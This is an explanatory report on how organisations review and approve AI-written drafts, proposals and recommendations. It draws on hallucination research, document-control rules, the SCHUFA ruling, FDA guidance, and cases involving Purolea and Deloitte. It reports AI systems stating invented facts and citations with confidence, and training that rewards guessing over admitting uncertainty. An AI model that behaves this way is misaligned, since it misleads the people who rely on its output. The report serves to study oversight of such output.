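# How organisations classify, review and approve AI output

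## What approval adds to an AI draft

Organisations now use AI systems to write maintenance procedures, consultancy reports, messages to patients, legal documents and software. AI output is anything such a system produces that a person or another system might use. Most of it starts as a draft, which somebody must check and edit before anyone may rely on it. Some of it becomes approved knowledge, which an authorised person has reviewed and released for others to rely on within a stated scope. A review gate is the point between the two where someone checks the item and then approves, returns or rejects it. Nuclear plants and drug factories used this kind of gate for human-written documents decades before chatbots existed.

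### How a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a program that uses patterns in a huge body of text to compute how probable each possible next word is. It picks a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not include looking up facts. Developers first fit the model to the text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it, often using ratings from people, to make its answers more useful and less often false.

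A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Why a date at all, and not "I don't know"? Part of the answer lies in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that the error rate in writing has a floor:

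error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misjudgement rate is how often the model gets the label wrong when used as a yes/no judge on an even mix of valid and false statements. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. For birthdays it is 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and the authors argue that it is small after pretraining. So where there is no pattern to learn, the model misjudges statements and therefore also writes false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bolt torque for a particular pump model seems to be a similar kind of fact, with no pattern to learn.

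Kalai and colleagues grant that post-training helps. But most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists human raters as another cause, since they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

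It is less clear how far hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable people find these systems, cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. That is a demanding standard, and the proof gives no error rate for any particular task. The paper also cites more encouraging evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, so their confidence is of some use in judging when they may be wrong.

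Many systems use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages that seem relevant to the request in a set of documents and adds them to the model's input before it writes. The answer can then draw on the actual manual and cite the page. This should help when the search finds the right passage, but it can also fetch the wrong one, or one from an old edition, and the model can still write something the passage doesn't support. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also applies to search-and-retrieval models.

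### A pump with one wrong number

In an invented example, a maintenance manager at a drug factory asks an AI system to write the procedure for replacing a pump's seal. The system retrieves the manufacturer's manual and produces fourteen clear steps, thirteen of which are right. Step 11, which reads as well as the others, gives the torque for the casing bolts (the turning force that the mechanic sets on the wrench) as 65 newton metres. The manual's figure for this pump is 45, and 65 is the figure for a larger pump in the same range, listed a few pages later. A mechanic who follows step 11 will overtighten the bolts, which can stretch them or crush the gasket, and the pump may start to leak some weeks later.

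The factory, the pump and both figures are made up, but US rules do require this kind of paperwork. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, the online text of the US rules for drug makers, requires written procedures for cleaning and maintaining equipment. Outside the drug industry, J. J. Keller's *Mechanical integrity* (2024) reproduces a US risk-management rule that requires written maintenance procedures for process equipment and lists pumps among that equipment.

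### Origin, accuracy and standing

People tend to confuse three questions about step 11: who or what produced it, whether it is correct, and whether a mechanic may rely on it. Answering one of them does not answer the other two.

In its guidance on quality documents, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) stresses that documented information, its term for both documents and records, can come "from any source", and that all of it within the quality system has to be under control. An AI-written procedure may therefore enter the system, but it must be controlled, as must a procedure written by the most experienced engineer on the site.

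If the system had written 45, every step of the draft would be correct, but it would still be a draft. A mechanic who used it would do the job properly, but nobody at the factory would have had good reason to expect that, because nobody had compared the steps with the manual. The drug rules apply the same principle to raw materials. Each lot of an ingredient has a status (quarantined, approved or rejected), and the factory must not use the lot until its quality control unit has released it. Even a drum of pure ingredient is off limits while in quarantine, just as a contaminated one would be, and releasing it changes only what people may do with it.

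An approved procedure can also be wrong. Suppose the reviewer skims step 11, the approver signs, and the procedure goes out to the workshop with the incorrect value of 65. An error that passes approval and reaches the people who rely on the item is called an escaped error. In one respect it is worse than the same error in a draft, because the factory now expects its mechanics to follow it. Approval gives permission to use an item, but it is only about as reliable as the check behind it.

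### Controlled documents

An approval cannot guarantee that the torque is right, but the industries that have worked with approved documents longest show fairly concretely what a factory gains from approval.

The nuclear industry was early to require document approval. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the quality-assurance criteria for nuclear plants went out for public comment on 17 April 1969. They require authorised staff to review documents and any changes to them for adequacy and approve them for release, and the approved documents must be used where the work is done. The US drug rules followed in 1978. Other industries have ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, meaning how an organisation runs its work so that its products keep meeting requirements. ISO first published it in 1987, according to NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16 2026*, and more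 than a million organisations in 189 countries now use it, according to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*. Under the 2015 edition, an organisation that creates or updates a document must ensure appropriate "review and approval for suitability and adequacy", as quoted in *"Documented Information" in ISO 9001:2015*, a handout from ASA, a trade body for aviation suppliers. The September 2026 edition keeps the fundamental requirements, as ANSI reads it, and none of the main changes that ANSI lists concerns AI.

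A document under rules like these is a controlled document. People may work only from its current approved version, and any change goes back through review. For drug production, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Written procedures; deviations* (2019) requires the responsible units to draft, review and approve written procedures, "including any changes", and the quality control unit to then review and approve them again.

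Approval under such a regime links a person to the item, though the rules differ on whether that person must be named. ISO's clause on creating documents does not specify who approves, while its clauses on releasing products and on changing production require a record of the individuals who authorised the step. The US drug rules give the duty to a department, the quality control unit. For the pump, a name is more useful than a department. When the bolts start to leak, somebody has to explain why step 11 was issued with the value 65, and somebody needs the authority to withdraw the procedure that same afternoon.

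Approval also sets a scope, because a draft can only be suitable for a particular use. In the pump example, 65 newton metres is the correct figure for the larger model. If an approver signs the procedure for seal replacement on this pump at this site, a reviewer can check it against one page of one manual. The approval doesn't cover someone who uses the procedure on a different pump next year, even if the numbers fit.

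Approval also fixes a version. ISO requires organisations to control changes to documents, for instance through version control, and to protect documents that serve as evidence from unintended alteration. With human authors, this mostly guards against unannounced edits. Language models add another reason to fix a version, because the same request can produce different text each time, as when a model gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Approving whatever the system answers about the pump would not cover any particular text, so the approver needs a fixed text to review and the mechanic needs to receive that same text.

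The mechanic also has to know where to find the approved procedure. Approval does not help much if a copy in a shared folder has 45 in it and another on the workshop wall has 65. Organisations therefore name a source of truth, which is the one place and the one current version they treat as authoritative on a matter. This is more pressing with retrieval, because a search program pointed at the shared folder may return old editions and abandoned drafts alongside the approved procedure unless someone has restricted what it can search.

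### What changes when the author is a machine

These rules apply whether a person or an AI writes the draft. The drug rules already require manufacturers to check computer-generated formulas and records for accuracy, as often and as closely as the system's complexity and reliability warrant. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea, a firm that had used AI agents to write its procedures. The agency applied the existing rule on approval, as BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) points out. AI does, however, change the conditions under which people apply the rules.

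When authors use AI, there is more to review. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used statistical traces of AI-assisted wording in preprint abstracts to compare authors who had begun to use AI with similar authors who had not. The adopters posted 36%, 53% and 60% more papers in the three repositories studied. This is an association, and the people who took up AI may have been about to become more productive anyway. The data also end in June 2024, before stronger models arrived. Still, a rise of that size in submissions per author does not increase the number of reviewers.

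Polished writing is also no longer the sign of effort it used to be. Hurried reviewers have always relied on how a document looks. A tidy, specific procedure suggested that the engineer had at least opened the manual, because writing one took work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested a version of this shortcut. They found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

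Job applications provide a second case, with better evidence on cause. In April 2023 the platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied then fell by 52%. Employers could not see which letters came from the tool, and the correlation also fell for letters written without it, so workers who wrote careful letters themselves lost their advantage. Employers put more weight on workers' track records instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same platform to simulate a market in which letters carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more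 often. This is an extreme case, and Cui and colleagues saw no change in overall hiring or wages in the months they observed. Cover letters also differ from maintenance procedures, but it seems likely that a supervisor who judges drafts by their polish is in much the same position as those employers.

Workers in the study by Cui and colleagues could edit the generated letter before sending it, but they mostly sent it with little or no change, even though the same worker was more likely to get an offer with letters that got more editing time. When no review gate forces a check, many people will apparently skip it, even to their own disadvantage.

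An AI system also cannot answer for its text as an engineer can. If an engineer had written step 11, the reviewer could ask where 65 came from, and the engineer could go back to the manual and see that they had used the wrong page. Asked the same question, the AI system generates more text by the same process and may cite a page that does not exist. It has no job or licence to lose. *Reviewing and Revising AI‑Assisted Drafts*, a practice guide for policy and health analysts, says that AI text is always provisional, like an internal note that nobody has reviewed, and that the analyst should be able to explain why every paragraph reads as it does. The BioPharm International article, by a quality lead at the drug maker Takeda and the head of the firm GxPilot, says that in drug manufacturing, fluency has no value as evidence unless the factory can trace the record back to approved sources and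 accountable review.

When an AI system writes a draft, the organisation relies more on the approver to catch errors. If an engineer writes a fourteen-step pump procedure, two people are responsible for it, the engineer and the person who releases it. The engineer doesn't want to look careless, and so has a reason to check the work before submitting it for approval. An AI draft doesn't get that first check unless the manager who asked for it takes on the author's role and checks every step against the manual.

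## How drafts, proposals and recommendations differ

The fourteen-step pump procedure was a draft for somebody to edit. The same AI system might propose a change to the inspection schedule for the pump's seals, or recommend that the shift manager stop the pump tonight. Someone has to approve or reject the proposal, and the shift manager has to decide on the recommendation fairly soon, so editing is not much use for either.

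### Three classes of output

A draft is AI output offered for checking and editing, so its recipient takes over the author's job. Accepting a draft commits the organisation to little at first, because the text still has to pass review. Once reviewers approve it, the organisation is responsible for all of it, including the sentences that nobody read closely. If nobody responds, the draft stays a draft. That is harmless as long as people can tell it is a draft, which becomes less certain after the file has been in a shared folder for a year.

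In August 2023, the Associated Press, the US news agency, published stricter standards on generative AI. It told its journalists to treat any output as unvetted source material and not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content. An editor can correct a draft and publish most of it, but a reporter who gets source material, such as an anonymous letter, checks its claims elsewhere and then writes a story. Under a similar rule, the manager at the drug factory would use the AI text as a list of things to look up and write the steps from the manual. That is slower, but the manager would probably have caught the wrong torque in step 11.

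A proposal asks for a specific change and takes effect only if someone accepts it. It has to state the change exactly, so that the recipient can compare the new version with the old one. A maintenance proposal might say "Change the inspection interval for this pump from twelve months to six", because "Inspect the seals more often" would give the planner nothing to enter in the schedule. Accepting the proposal commits the organisation at once, since mechanics will work to the new interval from that day. If nobody responds, the old interval stays in force. Programmers have long worked this way with pull requests, which are sets of line-by-line changes that wait until someone merges them into the shared code. Coding agents often deliver their work as pull requests too.

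A recommendation advises a course of action to the person making the decision. That person has to weigh it against information the system may not have, such as that the spare pump has been dismantled. Accepting the recommendation commits the organisation to the action on that person's authority, not the system's. Leaving a recommendation unanswered is riskier than leaving a draft unanswered. If the shift manager never reads the advice to stop the pump, the system takes no action and the pump keeps running on a worn seal. A recommendation therefore needs a named recipient and a deadline early enough for the answer to matter.

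The examples in this table are invented.

| Class | Pump plant | Clinic | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | A procedure for replacing the pump's seal | A reply to a patient who asked about side effects | A summary of a council meeting |
| Proposal | Change the seal inspection interval from twelve months to six | Add a penicillin allergy, found in a referral letter, to the patient's record | Correct a councillor's job title in a published story |
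| Recommendation | Stop the pump tonight and replace the seal | Consider a different antibiotic for this patient | Hold a story until a second source confirms it |

An item's class depends on how it is used, so the same wording can fall into different classes. "Tighten the casing bolts to 45 newton metres" is part of a draft when it appears in the new seal procedure. It is a proposal when the system submits it to replace the figure of 65 in a procedure already in force. It is a recommendation when it is offered to an engineer who is deciding whether to retighten the pumps in service. If a mechanic looks up the torque on a tablet, reads 45 and tightens the bolts, the answer has worked as an instruction, even if the banner at the top of the screen labels it as something else.

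### From offering options to acting unless vetoed

Engineers were sorting machine output by how much it leaves to a person long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were working on remotely operated underwater vehicles, where an operator at the surface shares control with a computer. They set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, roughly as follows:

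1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
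9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts without any reference to the person.

Recommendations sit at levels 2 to 4, and a proposal is level 5. From level 7 upwards the output no longer waits for anyone.

At both level 5 and level 6, the system names one action and a person can stop it, but the levels differ when that person is busy. Suppose the pump plant's system produces forty schedule changes a week and the planner has time to read thirty. At level 5, the other ten wait and the old intervals stay in force, while at level 6 they go into the schedule unread, and the schedule looks the same as if the planner had agreed to them all. An organisation that calls level 6 output a "proposal" is using the word for something that takes effect without acceptance.

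Software settings can also move an item along the scale without anyone renaming it. Many coding tools prompt the user to approve each command before running it, but also let the user turn these prompts off. With the prompts off, the tool is at about level 7, but its output may still have the same name on screen.

Drafts don't fit the scale well, because it describes decisions and actions, while a draft is mostly information. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and his co-authors split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. For example, an AI system at a clinic might condense a patient's forty-page record to one page without offering any advice. The system scores 1 on selecting a decision, since the doctor chooses the treatment unaided. It scores high on analysing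 information, because it determines which facts the doctor sees. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor could prescribe an unsafe antibiotic, even though the choice is the doctor's own.

An item can have more or less influence than its label suggests. A council in New Zealand and a credit agency in Germany show two ways this happens.

### A caveat in the small print

In August 2025 the new chief executive of Wellington City Council commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to analyse how the council worked and where it could save money. The report, *Future Fit Pōneke*, came out that November and cost NZ$435,000. Deloitte found that the council had 330 more staff than it should, which implied an 18.5% cut, and could save up to $79 million over three years, according to *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025) by RNZ, New Zealand's public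 broadcaster.

A public-service union objected the same day. According to PSA (2025), the report carried a fine-print warning that Deloitte's assumptions still needed validation and that nobody should base decisions on them. The union opposed the cuts, so it had reason to emphasise this caveat. If its account is fair, though, the document was both a recommendation and a draft, because the headline recommendation gave a precise number while the fine print carried the kind of warning that belongs on a draft.

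The chief executive seems to have read Deloitte's report more closely in line with its fine print. Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025) records that he called it a "diagnostic snapshot" and said the council's job was now to test Deloitte's views. But the figure of 330 was already in the news, and readers learned of the caveat mainly through a complaint from the union.

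Later checks found that Deloitte had counted current employees together with vacant roles and had used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group. About nine months after publication, a paper for a council meeting identified further errors, which RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) lists. Deloitte had counted every employee at a full-time salary regardless of their hours, had overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million, and had assumed that roles with "project" in the title were duplicates. According to the council paper, a more accurate figure was 284, before allowing for other assumptions that might also be wrong.

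How much of this was AI output is unclear. The mayor said in a radio interview that AI wrote "large chunks" of the report. Deloitte told RNZ that it uses AI-enabled tools where appropriate, that a human has to sign off any analysis and conclusions, and that it was satisfied with the report's conclusions. Neither identified any page that AI wrote, and people also double-count vacant posts without AI. The labelling problem is the same whether a person or AI made the mistake. A caveat like this protects readers only if it sits next to the number it qualifies and someone is responsible for validating that number. A machine-readable status would at least let software keep the warning attached when someone copies the figure into a slide.

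### When a score is already a decision

In Wellington, the person who received the report said he would test it, but German banks seem to have rarely departed from the output they received.

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates credit scores, which estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In this report's terms, SCHUFA was describing its score as less than a recommendation.

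The dispute concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be such a decision. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, that it could if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

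The Court considered the article's three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define that word, but according to its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles), a decision "may include a measure" that affects someone, and the Court found this broad enough to cover calculating a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. On this condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

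Whether Article 22 applies can depend on which step counts as the decision. If it is the bank's refusal, an employee who reads the score and types "no" might be enough to take the case outside Article 22, because the process is no longer solely automated. If it is the score, the employee acts after the decision has been made, so their involvement doesn't take the case outside Article 22.

The CJEU also had a practical reason for not treating the score as a mere "preparatory act". The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, and the bank would have to but generally wouldn't have it. Ruth Boardman, a law firm partner, writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit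 agency as well as the lender. Scoring of this kind is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The law firm Michalsons notes that the Court sent the case back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided such an authorisation.

The weak point is the word "strongly", for which the judgment gives no threshold. It is unclear whether a score would still count as a decision if a bank turned down 60% of applicants with low scores and read the other files with care. An analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear than the Court does that a score is a decision, and points out that the conclusion rests on the factual finding about refusals. The judgment also makes the legal standing of SCHUFA's output depend on how its customers behave, which SCHUFA can't fully control and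 may not know. Still, the Court's view seems closer to the truth than the company's own description, because applicants have good reason to care how a score was produced if it leads to refusal nine times in ten.

A second case concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to see the material and weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

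UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in UK law. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and any assessment of that involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows more automated decisions than the EU rule does, keeping tight restrictions mainly for sensitive data such as health records. In other cases the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. The bank employee who types "no" would probably not count as meaningful involvement under the UK test either. But the test applies to the person taking the decision, and it is less clear that it would cover a separate company that only supplies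 the score.

### Preparatory tasks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some allowance for AI that only prepares a decision, although the Court had rejected that description of SCHUFA's scoring. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment and credit scoring, and attaches duties to them such as technical documentation and human oversight. Under Article 6(3), as adopted, a system on that list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify for this exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, checks past decisions for unusual patterns without replacing the human assessment, or performs "a preparatory task" for an assessment.

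The recitals give modest examples of preparation, such as indexing and searching files or translating documents. Software that translates job applications before a recruiter reads them could plausibly fit. Software that ranks the applicants would still be high-risk, because Article 6(3) always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk, even if its task is preparatory. A credit score like SCHUFA's profiles people by definition, so if the software behind it counts as AI, calling the score preparatory would not exempt it either.

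The clinic's one-page summary, however, falls between translation and ranking, and many other tasks could too. A summary of a job application helps prepare the recruiter's assessment, but it also determines which parts of the applicant's career the recruiter reads about. It is hard to tell from the software alone whether this materially influences the outcome. Under the Act as adopted, the provider, which benefits from a lighter label, makes the initial judgement itself and must document it before putting the system on the market.

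### Whether a clinician can check the reasons

US regulation of medical software depends partly on whether the person who gets a recommendation is in a position to disagree with it. Since 2016, the legal definition of a medical device has excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates software outside this exclusion as a device. The agency gives its current interpretation of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version three weeks old.

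To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as a lab result or a treatment guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

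Whether software meets the last criterion depends on what the clinician can see. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends stating the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how its developers built and validated the algorithm. The clinician also needs the relevant facts about the particular patient, including what is unknown, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The torque figure for the pump would meet something like this test if it were shown beside the right page of the manual, but not if it appeared only as "45".

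The time available for review also matters, because a doctor with thirty seconds can't review the basis for a recommendation, however clearly the screen displays it. According to another article in the National Law Review, the FDA will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether independent review is possible.

The FDA's guidance distinguishes recommendations from directives. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment for the clinician to follow fails the third criterion, which requires software to inform the clinician's judgement rather than replace it. Taken literally, this would make developers add bad alternatives to a good answer. The FDA therefore says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This exception covers software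 that suggests one approved antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the agency will oversee it as a device. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of heart trouble can also avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

In one example, software may use a radiologist's own findings to write a proposed summary for the report, including a diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. If the software produces the findings from the image itself, it counts as a device. Both versions would give the radiologist an editable text, so the label "draft" could apply to either. They differ in how much of the thinking the radiologist has done before reading that text.

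The US test and the SCHUFA test would sometimes give different answers about the same clinic. The US criteria concern what the software is intended to do and what it shows, whereas the CJEU looked at what banks did with the score. Doctors might have the evidence on the screen but never open it, either because they lack time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Under the wording of the US criteria, the software could still count as support for an independent professional. An inquiry like the one in SCHUFA would count how often the doctors departed from the software's advice. A low count would not necessarily show a problem, because doctors who follow excellent advice 98% of the time may be right to do so. The count would mean more alongside a record of how often they opened the evidence.

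## What happens when unreviewed output is used as approved

Suppose the drug factory issues its pump procedure with a torque of 65 newton metres in step 11, and nobody has checked the step against the manual. A mechanic overtightens the bolts on one pump, and a new gasket will probably fix the damage. Then an engineer at another site copies the procedure, and a trainer puts the figure on a slide. Some months later the factory loads its procedures into an AI assistant. A mechanic who asks it for the torque gets 65, with a link to the site's procedure as the source. Even if the factory then corrects step 11, mechanics may still use the wrong figure.

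### Purolea's unreviewed procedures

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, relied on AI-written documents without reviewing them. The firm made homeopathic drugs such as "Dermveda Extra Strength Shingles Relief". FDA investigators inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the agency issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April. In such letters, the FDA lists violations it may later punish, for instance by seizing products.

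The owner told investigators she used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA rules. The agents had produced drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits that an ingredient or finished drug must meet, and a master record is the template that staff follow for every batch. An error in either can recur in each batch until someone changes the document.

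The FDA told Purolea that a firm which uses AI to help create documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It treated Purolea's failure to do so as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c). That paragraph of the US drug rules makes a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It does not mention AI or any other author.

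The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without gathering evidence that its manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification, a step called process validation. The owner replied that she had not known the law required this, because the AI agent had never told her.

An omission like this is harder to catch than the wrong torque in step 11. A reviewer with the pump manual open can see that 65 should be 45, but may not notice that the law requires another document unless they have a separate list of requirements. Purolea seems to have relied on the agent both to write the documents and to work out which ones it needed, so the owner had no second source that could have shown that one was missing.

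The FDA set a condition that covers both uses. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI to help meet the manufacturing rules, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". That is wider than 211.22(c), which covers procedures and specifications. Taken literally, it would include the answer to a passing question about whether a test is necessary. The FDA wrote this to one firm, not as a general rule, but other manufacturers would be unwise to assume that it reads the law differently for them. The condition also doesn't ensure that the person who clears the output knows what is missing. The agency's separate advice to hire a qualified consultant would probably help more with that.

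Purolea had many problems besides its use of AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading-bay door that opened directly onto the manufacturing space. The firm had released finished drugs without testing them for microbes, had not properly tested its ingredients, and had trusted suppliers' certificates without checking their reliability. One ingredient carried a risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere in the world. The FDA also considered two of the products to be unapproved new drugs. It listed three numbered violations of the manufacturing rules and discussed AI under the last, which concerned the quality unit.

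The letter is strong evidence of how the FDA applies its rules to AI documents, but weak evidence of how much harm such documents do, because the agency did not quote any AI-written sentence that was wrong or report that anyone had fallen ill. The factory also had leaves on the floor, so it would have failed its inspection whoever had written its procedures.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter, but some of its products were still on sale and within their expiry dates. The FDA asked how the firm would verify that those products met their specifications. A manufacturer can withdraw a bad procedure quickly, but that does not correct products already made under it.

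### Invented sources in published reports

A published report is meant for other people to quote, and most of them will assume the publisher checked it, whereas a procedure mostly stays inside the factory.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* explains that this welfare system automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that do not exist. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge with identifying the errors as hallucinations. Deloitte has admitted that it used generative AI in producing the report.

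DEWR learned of the problem from a journalist. In emails that DEWR later released, the journalist wrote that a welfare academic had concerns about "a significant number of errors", and a deputy secretary asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* also show a further query on 27 August about the report's citations of court cases. So the report had passed whatever review Deloitte gave it, and DEWR had accepted it as final, before an outside reader noticed that some of its sources did not exist.

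The department published a corrected version of the "Final Report" on 3 October. The report's web page, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), shows that the department replaced this version on 3 February 2026, seven months after the report's original date, to make further corrections.

Accounts of the refund differ, partly because the amount came out late. The department first confirmed only that Deloitte would repay the final instalment and declined to give a figure, according to a press story reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Headlines that put "repay" next to "$440,000" could easily leave readers thinking that Deloitte had returned the whole fee. The refund was A$97,587, or about 22% of the contract. The Finance Department gave that figure at a Senate hearing on 8 October, as reported the next day in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s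 unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Greens were attacking Deloitte and wanted the refund to look small, but they were repeating an official answer from a public hearing, which opponents could easily have corrected. They also complained that Deloitte had not yet apologised. Deloitte apologised on 14 October in a letter to the head of the department (Deloitte, 2025).

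A departmental spokesman said that, despite the invented sources, the substance of the review stood and the recommendations had not changed. A critic in the story that RealKM reproduces replied that nobody could trust recommendations with such a flawed foundation. The department may be right that the auditors' own examination of the IT system supports the recommendations without the invented sources. If so, those sources added nothing to the analysis, and readers who took them as evidence had less support than they thought. If part of the analysis did rely on them, somebody needed to redo that part rather than just replace the sources with real ones that happen to agree with the text.

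Other organisations have had similar trouble. South Africa withdrew an AI policy, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published faulty footnotes. Accenture blames human error for the problems in one of its reports, which is plausible because people copied references without opening them long before chatbots existed. An outsider can usually establish that a source doesn't exist but can't tell who or what invented it.

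KPMG removed one of its own reports, but other people had already cited it. Someone who follows one of those citations will find a dead link and may reasonably conclude that the page has moved, because dead links are common. The claim remains in the documents that cited the report, which now look like sources in their own right. If three articles repeat the claim, a reader may count three sources when the only source was the removed report.

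GPTZero, which found several of these cases, sells tools for detecting AI-written text. Readers don't have to take the company's word for these findings, because anyone can check whether a reference exists. But its business gains most from embarrassing famous names, and that probably affects which reports it searches and which results it publicises.

None of these cases gives an error rate. Estimating one would require checking a random sample of all the reports that consultancies and governments write with AI, including those that attracted no attention. The known cases also lean heavily towards invented references, which are easy to prove from a desk, whereas a wrong torque value looks like any other number until somebody checks the right manual. As far as anyone has shown, Wellington's figure of 330 surplus staff did not rest on an invented source, which may partly explain why its errors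 took so long to come out.

### Fabricated references in medicine

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a count of fabricated references in biomedical research, with a denominator, as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. In the passage quoted by beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, they define a fabricated reference as one whose claimed title matches no existing publication.

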